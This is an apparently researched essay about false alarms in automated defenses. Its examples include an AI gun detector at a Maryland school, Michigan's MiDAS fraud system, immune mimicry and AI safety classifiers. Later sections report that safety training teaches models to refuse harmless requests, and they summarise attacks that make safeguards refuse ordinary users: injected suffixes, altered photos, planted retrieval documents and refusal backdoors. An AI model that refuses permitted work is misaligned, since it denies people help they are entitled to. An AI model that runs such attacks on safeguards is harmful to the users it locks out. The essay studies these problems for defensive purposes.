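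The probe also averages its scores over several *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in, because one odd token could produce a high score in a harmless answer. The researchers trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens. In use it relies on a running average, so several tokens in a row have to look dangerous before it escalates.

Reading the request and answer together helps because the same words can mean different things in different conversations. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another that was given only the answers. The table shows the percentage of production traffic that each design refused.

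| System | Refused (percent) |
|---|---|
| Earlier system, as reported in 2025 | 0.38 |
| Earlier design, in the 2026 comparison | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 0.038 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036 |
| Final system, with the probe | 0.050 |

Most of the drop from 0.38 to 0.05 percent did not come from staged checking. The earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent in the newer comparison, and the final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Anthropic chose the final system because it was harder to defeat and needed about an eighth as much computing as the two-stage version without the probe. The main lesson about false positives is that an oversensitive screen that uses little computing need not lead to many refusals if a better classifier checks what it flags.

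Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refusals, including correct ones. The difference is probably small, because few users ask for help with such weapons. But the figure is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry or biology. The paper reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but does not give the rate for the final system. The 0.05 percent also cannot be compared with the 5 percent of sessions in which Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered, because those safeguards covered many more subjects and a session can contain many requests.

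The paper also provides some evidence on whether detectors make the same mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. So detectors trained on the same data can still complement each other if they examine different things, as the probe does with the model's internal activity and the classifier does with the text. However, the researchers measured this on attempted attacks, and detectors that miss different attacks might still flag the same harmless chemistry question.

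### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The false alarm at Kenwood High School in October 2025 passed through several checks, one of which worked. Omnilert's software searches the school district's camera footage for guns. Omnilert's staff review possible threats before forwarding them to trained district safety staff, who validate or cancel each alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline for the evening of October 20.

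| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. |

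The principal reported the alert without knowing that the district had canceled it 11 minutes earlier, in a decision that involved a police department official. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported the office's findings that November. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had searched the area and found nothing.

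The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. The district says staff outside the safety office get these messages only "for awareness purposes." But anyone who receives a picture of an apparent gunman can call the police, and most people would feel obliged to.

On November 17, 2026, Taki Allen and three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. The details that follow are allegations from their complaint, which no court has tested yet. At least six police cars arrived, and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. They made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that one officer said, "It's the Omnilert," and another thanked the boys for not running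 away. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original footage.

Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint's charge that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts." This charge seems too strong, because the district had a procedure and its safety staff followed it. But the inspector general could not confirm that principals had received the training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records.

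### The bag or the hand

Accounts differ on what triggered the alarm. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding an unidentified object near his hip or pocket. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the object's reflective surface also contributed.

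These accounts may all be partly right, since a shiny bag and the hand holding it could together look more like a gun than either would alone. If the bag was the problem, Omnilert could add pictures of snack bags to its training data. But if the problem was how the bag was held, a student holding a phone or an umbrella the same way might set off the next alarm.

The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias," reasoning that it examines moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group without identifying who belongs to it, for example if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin. Settling the question would require comparing false-positive rates across groups. Testing the software cannot show whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, a question raised by Allen's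 grandfather, Lamont Davis.

### How often reviewers overrule the software

Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that reviewers in Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. At those rates, fewer than 4 of every 10,000 flagged objects would lead to a call.

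The lawsuit cites the same investigation to allege that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. But some involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90 percent probability of a gun in Allen's case. If scores that high were typical of the alerts that reached the district, they cannot have been accurate probabilities, because far more of the alerts would have involved a gun. Reviewers might judge an image more independently if they saw the score only after deciding.

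These figures show that people are willing to reject automated alerts, but not that they reject the right ones. A reviewer who canceled every alert would produce almost the same figures. The district could test its reviewers by occasionally mixing in staged footage, some showing realistic guns, after informing the police. Review also costs money. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student, for Omnilert's monitoring service.

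Reviewers' working conditions also affect whether they can stop a false alarm. The district's reviewers had pictures to examine, and canceling alerts was a routine part of their job. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had only a radar symbol and about a minute to decide. In both cases a person could stop the response, but only the district's reviewers had a realistic chance to do so. Even they relied on the same camera image that had misled the software and Omnilert's staff, so a worse image could have misled them too.

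### Making a cancellation reach everyone

The Kenwood reviewers made the right decision, but it did not stop the police because the original alert was still in circulation. A cancellation has to reach everyone who can act on the alarm, including people who received the alarm only for information and anyone they might have told.

Regulatory T cells do this more reliably by consuming IL-2, the alarm signal, before other cells can respond to it. They also work close to the signal's source. *Adequate immune response ensured by binary IL-2 and graded CD25 expression* cites a study that found clusters of regulatory T cells, usually with an IL-2-producing cell at the center.

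A school could withdraw an alert in a similar way. Instead of texting a picture, the system could send a link to a page that shows the alert's current status. When a reviewer cancels the alert, the page would replace the picture and video with a cancellation notice, even on phones where it was already open. The inspector general made a similar recommendation, asking staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The office also asked the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts, and to train senior staff and the police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations.

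An app can't take back a screenshot or a phone call, so the police need their own check. Each Omnilert alert could carry a number, and a dispatcher who receives a report based on an alert could use that number to look up the alert's status while sending officers. At Kenwood, the lookup would have taken a few seconds, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. The dispatcher should still send help if the caller has seen a gun in person, because a canceled alert is evidence only about what was in the picture.

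## Limiting and undoing the harm of a false alarm

Some false alarms will get past every check. The harm they do depends on how drastic the response is and whether anyone can reverse it.

### Slowing a suspect down

In 2000, commercial intrusion detectors could already cut connections and kill programs, but most organizations could not safely use these features because a mistake might disconnect a legitimate user's computer from the network. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, thought it infeasible to eliminate false positives, so they tried to limit the harm each one caused. Their system, pH (short for "process homeostasis"), slows a suspicious program down, slightly at first and then drastically.

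pH monitors the requests that each program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. It works like this:

1. While a program runs normally, pH records which requests come shortly before which others.
2. Once this record is stable, pH counts a request as an anomaly if it follows an earlier request in a way that the record does not contain.
3. If there are *n* anomalies among the program's last 128 requests, and *n* is at least 1, pH delays the next request by 2^*n* × *c* hundredths of a second. The administrator chooses *c*.

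In the experiments *c* was 4, which gives these delays.

| Anomalies in the last 128 requests | Delay before each request |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 0.16 seconds |
| 3 | 0.32 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes |
| 18 | 2.9 hours |

A single anomaly delays a program by about 10 seconds in total, spread over 128 requests, and then the delays stop. Four anomalies close together delay it by about 80 seconds.

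Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a Linux computer. The first used a hidden password in the remote login program, and pH's delays slowed the intruder but did not prevent the break-in. The second overflowed the same program's memory, and the intruder got in but had to wait 0.64 seconds for every request. The third exploited a flaw in the operating system through the mail program. One process produced 47 anomalies, and delays of at least two hours effectively stopped the attack. pH could also block a suspicious program from starting another. This stopped both login attacks, even without delays, but had no effect on the mail attack.

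The researchers also ran pH on their own computers. A desktop clock and a battery monitor slowed down when someone moved a window or switched desktops. These programs make so many requests that pH had treated its record of their normal behavior as complete before it had seen much of it. The X server, which controls the display for other programs, had the same problem, and the delays could freeze a user's whole session. The researchers could tell pH to tolerate a program, which canceled its delay. They avoided most of the trouble with the X server by starting and stopping it a few times so that pH could learn the pattern.

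Somayaji and Forrest argue that occasional false alarms do not matter much if each response is small. But the same delay does more harm to a program that every other program needs than to a clock. Delays could also become permanent. In the memory attack, the delay passed to the intruder's command shell and stayed there because pH updates its count only for programs with a stable record. An honest user whose login caused a false alarm could have faced the same permanent delay.

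### Organs the body cannot replace

The immune system also responds less strongly where a mistake would do permanent damage. Inflamed skin usually heals, but the nerve cells of the human retina do not grow back, and the brain replaces few of its neurons. A strong immune response in either place can do more lasting damage than the infection.

Immunologists call such organs *immune-privileged*. Tight seals between the cells of their blood vessels keep many immune cells out. The fluid at the front of the eye contains proteins that suppress inflammation, and some cells in the eye carry Fas ligand, a protein that can kill activated T cells that enter. Partly for this reason, surgeons can often transplant a cornea without matching the tissue types of donor and patient. The usual explanation is that evolution favored milder immune responses in tissue that cannot be replaced, which is plausible but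 hard to test.

The protection is incomplete. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells enter the brain and attack the insulation around nerve fibers. Keeping T cells away from an organ may also leave them less tolerant of it. For example, a deep wound to one eye occasionally leads the immune system to attack both eyes, apparently because the wound exposes proteins that T cells rarely encounter.

A machine defense can also treat some parts of the system it protects as privileged, such as the X server, the Windows file that McAfee's update removed, or the computers in an emergency room. The defense could raise an alarm about these parts but need human approval to disable them. It should still monitor them closely, because attackers will want to hide in the parts it can't disable without approval.

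### A scale of responses

Most defenses have options between doing nothing and attacking. An operator can rank the possible responses from easiest to hardest to reverse, and decide how much certainty each step up requires.

Suppose a bank suspects a theft of $1,000. Asking the customer to confirm the payment causes an honest person $10 worth of trouble and prevents $800 of the loss on average. Freezing the account costs an honest person $110 and prevents $950. Closing it costs an honest person $2,110 and prevents the whole loss. These figures are invented, but the pattern is probably common, because mild responses often prevent much of the harm.

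The bank should compare each response with the next milder one. Let Δ*F* be the extra harm to an innocent person and Δ*M* the extra loss that the stronger response prevents if the suspect is a thief. By the same reasoning as the cost rule for thresholds, the stronger response is worthwhile when the probability of theft, *p*, satisfies

*p* > Δ*F* / (Δ*F* + Δ*M*)

Asking the customer for confirmation does $10 of harm if the customer is honest and provides $800 of protection if there is fraud, so it makes sense when the probability of fraud is above 10/810, or about 1 percent. Freezing the account adds $100 of harm and $150 of protection, so it is justified only above 40 percent. Closing the account adds another $2,000 of harm and only $50 of protection, so it is justified only above about 98 percent. If the bank had compared freezing with doing nothing, the cutoff would have been about 10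 percent, and it would have frozen many honest customers' accounts when asking for confirmation was enough.

The table extends this to other defenses. The last column is a judgment, since the right level depends on the costs in each case.

| Response | Example | What a mistake can leave behind | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Log what a program does | Some loss of privacy | A weak suspicion |
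| Slow | Hold a payment for an hour | A missed deadline | A suspicion, even if most are wrong |
| Ask for proof | Ask a customer to confirm a payment | Exclusion of honest people who cannot answer | A suspicion, even if most are wrong |
| Isolate | Quarantine a file, freeze an account | Unpaid rent, a stopped hospital computer | Roughly even odds, or less in an emergency |
| Expel | Delete a file, close an account, end benefits | Lost data or income | Strong evidence, after the suspect has had a chance to reply |
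| Use force | Send armed police, fire a missile | Injury or death | Near certainty from independent evidence, unless waiting would probably cost lives |

Sending a flagged request to a weaker AI model, as Anthropic does, is one of the milder responses for people whose work the weaker model can do.

The exception in the last row is hard to apply. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado believed they were in that situation. Training can make the exception rarer by teaching people to try something milder first. A police officer who stays behind cover and calls out to a student has more time to see that the object is a bag of chips.

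### Updates that reach every machine at once

A new detection rule can cause false alarms on thousands of machines at once, so even a mild response can do great harm. Releasing the rule in stages limits the harm. Suppose a company sends a rule to 1 percent of a million machines, then to 10 percent, then to the rest, waiting an hour after each of the first two stages. A fault that appears within an hour will affect 10,000 machines instead of a million, but 90 percent of the machines will wait two hours for the new protection. That delay would have mattered little for the low-threat virus in the McAfee case but might matter a lot during a fast-moving attack. In such an attack, the company could shorten the waits but should not skip the first stage.

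The first group to receive an update also has to be varied. McAfee's update broke one version of Windows, so a trial on newer machines would have missed the fault. A short wait cannot reveal a fault like CrowdStrike's, which did no damage until a later rule used the missing field.

Rollback should begin automatically, because computers can fail faster than people can read the reports. Two useful triggers are a jump in the number of machines that stop responding and a new rule that suddenly flags the same file almost everywhere. A real outbreak could also cause either, so the system should automatically pause the release and set the rule to log detections without acting on them while people decide whether the file is safe. Each machine should also keep its previous rules and restore them by itself if it cannot restart or reach the network after an update, since it cannot receive a correction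 without a connection.

Withdrawing a bad rule does not reverse what it has already done. The defense needs a log of which rule caused which action, so that the operator can find and restore all the affected files or accounts. Quarantining files first is safer, because a deleted file may be beyond recovery. Restoring people's income and reputations is much harder, as the state of Michigan found.

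### How Michigan's computer found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Until August 2015, the system decided many cases without human involvement. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how an automated flag led to an automated questionnaire and then to an automated decision.

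Many flags came from a crude estimate of income. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and MiDAS divided the total evenly among the weeks. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, vLex's copy of an earlier opinion in the same case, calls this "income-spreading." Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. The formula would spread the $6,000 over all 13 weeks, or $462 a week, making the honest claims look false.

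The questionnaire gave people little chance to correct this. Failing to return it led to a finding of fraud, and so did choosing certain multiple-choice answers, according to a federal appeals court's 2023 opinion published by FindLaw. Midpage's summary of an earlier appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), adds that the questions did not explain what had raised the suspicion. A finding ended the person's benefits immediately and brought a fourfold penalty. The state could then take the money from tax refunds and wages. Hyon Pak, one of the people who sued, lost three years of federal tax refunds because of false findings, according to the district court's 2018 account.

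Michigan later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from this period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the two groups, and SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total.

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
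|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, with staff involved | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. These cases were still false positives, because MiDAS had accused the people of fraud. The state also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few dishonest people may have benefited from missing records.

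Staff involvement seems to have helped, although the cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with. It did not solve the problem, because staff often relied on the same averaged wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 of the staff-involved cases. Averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounted for 72 percent of the reversals. Another 15 percent occurred because the agency reached the person and learned something new.

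Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made a similar mistake by spreading a year's income evenly over two-week periods. Robodebt mainly demanded repayment of supposed debts, whereas MiDAS also found people guilty of fraud.

### Why the errors lasted two years

Many people did not know what the agency had accused them of. The district court found that the forms MiDAS sent did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes an April 2016 state audit, which found that poor notice in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time. Failing to respond then counted against them, so a letter sent to an old address could produce a fraud finding that looked the same in the agency's records as one based on evidence.

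The people who did appeal had to wait. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog, which included all kinds of appeals, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. An advocate told the station about people who took time off work to attend a hearing and found when they arrived that the case had been dismissed.

People who got a ruling on appeal usually won. The state auditor found that fraud was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds. Those results should have been a clear warning, but each ruling corrected one case while the formula kept producing wrong fraud findings. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7 percent.

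The agency stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 but did not finish its review until August 2017, so some people waited almost four years for a correction. It then had to refund more than $20.8 million. In 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticized the system but ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

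### Learning which alarms were false

An operator that never learns the outcomes of its alarms cannot know how many were false. Appeals provide some evidence, but they can make the number of false alarms seem higher or lower than it is.

Michigan made about 67,700 fraud findings in the period, and people appealed 4,955 of them. If judges overturned 92 percent of the appealed findings, in line with the auditor's figure, the agency knew of about 4,560 errors, or 7 percent of all findings. The true error rate would be that low only if everyone who did not appeal was guilty, and it would be 92 percent if the people who appealed were typical. From the appeals alone, it could have been anywhere from 7 to 99 percent. The later review found errors in about 70 percent of the cases that nobody had appealed.

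If the agency had carefully investigated 400 randomly chosen findings in the first few months, it would have known the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. The investigators would have had to contact people and employers, because rereading the computer's file would only have repeated its mistake.

By investigating alarms, the operator can calculate the share that are false. To calculate the share of innocent people who get flagged, the operator also needs to know how many innocent people the system examined. To find what the system missed, the operator has to investigate some cases that raised no alarm.

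Responding to an alarm can destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was honest, because a blocked theft leaves the customer nothing to dispute. The bank could allow a small random share of flagged low-value payments and see which ones customers later dispute. It would lose a little money to thieves, and should repay any customer affected, but it would gain a fair test of its filter. This method should not be used for threats such as pathogens or missiles, where letting a real one through could kill people.

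Wrong outcomes in training data are worse than missing ones. If Michigan had trained a new model on MiDAS's findings, the model would have learned that people who do not answer questionnaires commit fraud. It would also have scored very well on any test that used those findings as the correct answers.

### What makes an appeal work

People can contest an alarm only if they know about it. An agency should state the accusation plainly in its notice, check that the notice arrived, and treat a failure to reply as missing information rather than a confession.

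The notice also needs a reason that the person can check. Someone told "Our records show that you earned $462 in the week of May 4" can reply with a pay stub, which is harder to do if the notice only says "you may have misreported income." BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer group, argues that people who get no insight into a decision cannot challenge it. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Attackers can learn from explanations too, so a bank might name the payment that looked suspicious but not the score that would have avoided suspicion.

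The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is over. Someone who has lost both benefits and a tax refund may not be able to get by for months until a hearing. A Michigan judge eventually ruled that the agency could not collect supposed overpayments from people who were appealing them, according to The Michigan Star's *Audit*. Waiting is riskier when a real attacker could use the time to do more damage. A bank can reasonably hold a suspicious transfer during an appeal, but it should let the customer keep paying rent, and the hold should end on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

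The reviewer must be able to reject the rule as well as its result, because a second official who applies the same wage formula will usually get the same answer. Michigan's administrative judges were more independent, and in the year to September 2016 they reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions of all kinds. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable at the time, because hearings often bring out facts that the agency did not have.

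A successful appeal should also help people who did not appeal. Once a judge rejects an averaged wage, the agency can look up every other finding that used one and reopen it. The agency should also add the corrected cases to the data for training and testing the next version. But appeals come mostly from people who have the time, confidence or legal help to file one, so they make a poor training set on their own. Cases from the random sample would help balance them.

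### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act contains rules on human oversight and explanation, but the most important ones are not yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
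| AI that is part of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | August 2, 2030 |

Other high-risk systems that are in use before the rules take effect will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. For remote biometric identification, which includes some face recognition, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this check for police,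 migration, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can be especially serious.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and other laws can restrict it.

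Article 86 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, because the amendments did not postpone it, but it has no practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained, when the delay was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The final law postponed those rules too, so the right should become usable for Annex III uses in December 2027.

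Even then, the two articles will provide only part of a working appeal. Article 86 does not suspend a penalty or supply an independent reviewer, and Article 14 does not require anyone to find out whether an alarm was right. Many defenses also fall outside these rules. The Act exempts purely military systems, and Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, which should cover most banks' fraud filters. Annex III does list benefit decisions, but according to the Act's introduction, the definition of AI should not cover software that only follows rules written by people. MiDAS used logic trees that the agency had programmed, so a European copy might not count as AI.

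## False alarms that are provoked or that spread

An infection or an attacker can provoke a false alarm, and one false alarm can lead to more. Multiple sclerosis (MS), in which immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibers, may involve both processes.

### A virus that resembles the brain

The strongest known risk factor for MS is Epstein-Barr virus (EBV), which about 95 percent of adults carry, usually without knowing it. So few people are free of the virus that researchers struggled for years to find a comparison group. In 2022 Bjornevik and colleagues overcame this by using blood samples from more than 10 million young adults in the US military, 955 of whom developed MS during their service.

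The researchers had suitable samples from 801 of these patients. At first 35 were uninfected, and 34 of those caught EBV before their MS began. Infection raised the risk of MS about 32-fold. That figure is imprecise because it depends on the one patient who stayed uninfected, and the true value could be anywhere from about 4 to 245. But a similar virus, cytomegalovirus, did not raise the risk, and a marker of nerve damage rose in patients' blood only after they caught EBV. This is strong evidence that EBV helps cause MS, whatever the exact size of the effect.

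One proposed explanation is *molecular mimicry*, in which part of a microbe resembles part of the body, so an immune response to the microbe also attacks the body. The proposed mimic here is the viral protein EBNA1. *Roadmap for understanding mechanisms on how Epstein–Barr virus triggers multiple sclerosis* reports that MS patients' antibodies differed most from other people's in their reaction to one stretch of EBNA1. Part of that stretch closely matches GlialCAM, a protein on cells that support and insulate nerve fibers. *Infectious Agents in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that a stretch of 47 amino acids in EBNA1 contains four sequences resembling proteins found in the human nervous system.

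*The enigmatic links between Epstein-Barr virus infection and multiple sclerosis* describes how researchers found the cross-reaction. They reconstructed antibodies from the spinal fluid of nine MS patients, and those from six of the nine bound EBNA1. They tested one of these antibodies against a large collection of human proteins, and it also bound GlialCAM. They then immunized mice with a fragment of EBNA1 and gave them an MS-like disease. These mice became more severely paralyzed and lost more nerve insulation than mice immunized with a scrambled version of the fragment.

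The mouse experiment shows that a response to EBNA1 can worsen a disease that researchers started in another way, but not that the response can start MS in a person. In earlier research on hepatitis B as a possible trigger, rabbits injected with a fragment of a protein from the virus developed MS-like damage and antibodies against nerve insulation. According to *Molecular mimicry revisited*, nobody has since shown that natural hepatitis B infection causes MS.

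Roughly 3 in 1,000 American adults have MS, so about 299 of every 300 people who carry EBV do not have the disease. Mimicry alone cannot explain who falls ill. *The EBV-MS connection* reports that only 20 to 25 percent of MS patients have the cross-reaction between EBNA1 and GlialCAM, and that some healthy people have antibodies to both proteins. Genes and other controls on the immune system must matter too. For example, *The multiple sclerosis exposome* reports a higher risk in people whose killer T cells are bad at controlling the autoimmunity that EBV induces. EBV may also act without mimicry, since the B cells it infects can help self-reactive cells survive.

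### How an attack widens

An *epitope* is the small part of a protein that an antibody or a T-cell receptor recognizes. In *epitope spreading*, an immune attack on one epitope spreads to others. The attack kills cells, which spill proteins that the immune system rarely encounters. Antigen-presenting cells pick up these proteins and display them while the damage is still producing danger signals, and T cells that recognize them join the attack. Mice immunized with one piece of a protein in nerve insulation later develop T cells against other pieces. *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis* suggests that MS may begin with mimicry and then spread this way.

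In Matzinger's account, healthy tissue ends an accidental attack by giving no second signal. Epitope spreading shows how this safeguard can fail. If the attack keeps damaging tissue, the damage keeps supplying the second signal, and removing the original trigger may come too late to stop the attack.

A machine defense can do something similar when it treats a connection to a suspect as evidence. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes an account, then automatically flags the people who recently sent it money, and freezes some of their accounts too. If each wrongful freeze leads to *m* more on average, and *m* is less than 1, the expected total from one mistake is

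1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

One mistake becomes two when *m* is 0.5 and ten when *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the chain can continue until the bank runs out of connected customers. Fraud investigators need to trace money between accounts, so the bank should not ignore connections. But it should freeze a second account only on evidence that would still count if the first customer turned out to be innocent. When it clears the first customer, it should also reopen every case that began with that account.

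### Harmless phrases that models learn to refuse

Safety training can produce something like molecular mimicry in AI models. The harmful requests that developers use to teach a model to refuse also contain harmless wording. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "create a video." In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to associate such phrases with refusal, and then refuse honest people who use them.

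To test this, they removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 with most of its safeguards removed refused 4 percent of the resulting harmless requests. After safety training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of these harmless requests. Rewording them made refusals less common, but the model still refused 96 percent of the loosest paraphrases.

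Developers usually add harmless examples to prevent this. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 they made by cleaning up the harmful ones.

| Percentage of requests | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems refused | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Database questions refused | 1 | 99 | 5 |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects refused | 10 | 96 | 56 |
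| Harmful requests answered | 86 | 1 | 8 |

The matched examples worked far better, although the model answered more of the harmful requests and still refused over half of the harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Those questions matter most to honest people whose work sounds dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap on math problems is too wide for counting errors to explain.

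### Attackers who make a defense block its own side

An attacker can cause false positives deliberately. In the mid-2000s, researchers were building systems that monitored a network for new worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves) and automatically wrote signatures to block them. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could get such a system to write signatures that matched legitimate traffic, which would cut off the network's own users. They called this an *allergy attack*.

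Researchers tested the attack on a system called Autograph, using requests for three pages on their university's website. Each test had ten rounds, and with every workable combination of settings, at least eight rounds produced a signature that would block the page, even though the researchers had already put the three requests and five related ones on Autograph's list of harmless content. They used recorded traffic with no other activity on the network, so a real attack would probably have needed more effort.

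The obvious remedy is to compare each new signature with a store of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok thought this too slow and memory-intensive, which is less of a problem on today's computers. Their other objection still applies, because an attacker who can guess what a future page's address will look like can provoke a signature that blocks it, and no store of past traffic will contain a match. Their *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) describes two more attacks that get past this kind of check. They also doubted that human review would help, because administrators who had to approve every signature would turn the system off.

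Chung and Mok judged one design, Vigilante, to be resistant. It waits until an attack starts to take over a program, replays the attack in isolation, and works out which features of the input made it succeed. The signature covers only those features, so harmless traffic should not match. Another system, TaintCheck, also detected real attacks accurately, but it never checked that the part of the attack it used as a signature was the part that did the damage. An attacker could therefore put a piece of someone's legitimate request inside a real attack, and TaintCheck might use that piece as the signature.

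### Making safety classifiers refuse ordinary users

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tried the same idea on AI models' safeguards. They assumed an attacker could insert a short piece of text into a user's requests, for example by tampering with the user's software. The text looked fairly innocuous, but it caused safeguards to reject harmless questions about subjects such as math and programming.

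An attacker with full access to the classifier Llama Guard 3 could block more than 97 percent of requests by adding text to the end of them. An attacker who could only send it queries blocked 85 percent. Against GPT-4o, the best result with query-only access was under 16 percent. These models are now old, and the rates are a poor guide to current ones. It is more worrying that Llama Guard became easier to attack with each version, which suggests that its developers were not testing for this kind of attack.

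Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, did the same with pictures, changing ordinary photographs in ways people would be unlikely to notice. Four classifiers then rejected 76 to 86 percent of realistic requests that included the altered photographs. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to use them. The researchers could also choose the false label, getting a classifier to mark a harmless picture as sexual or violent about four times in five. Such a label could do much more harm than a refusal if a company suspends or reports users because of it.

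Defenses against these attacks are still weak. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing methods against the text attack. Both reduced its success, but the classifiers then caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and flagged more than 10 percent of harmless ones. Compressing or blurring the pictures cut one attack's success rate only from 78 percent to between 61 and 71 percent.

More promisingly, Shi and colleagues found that pictures made to fool one classifier fooled each of the others less than 4 percent of the time. A company that acted only when two different classifiers agreed would have stopped nearly all of these false alarms. It would also miss more real threats, and an attacker who knew about both classifiers could try to fool both at once.

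Other researchers have found the same weakness elsewhere in AI systems. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that a single document planted in the collection an AI system searches can make the system refuse a particular question, although such documents were easy to detect. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that hidden triggers that cause refusals are harder to suppress than other triggers, probably because they rely on the same parts of the model as genuine refusals. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defenses against malicious instructions and finds none that protects users' access to the system.

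### Watching the same district again

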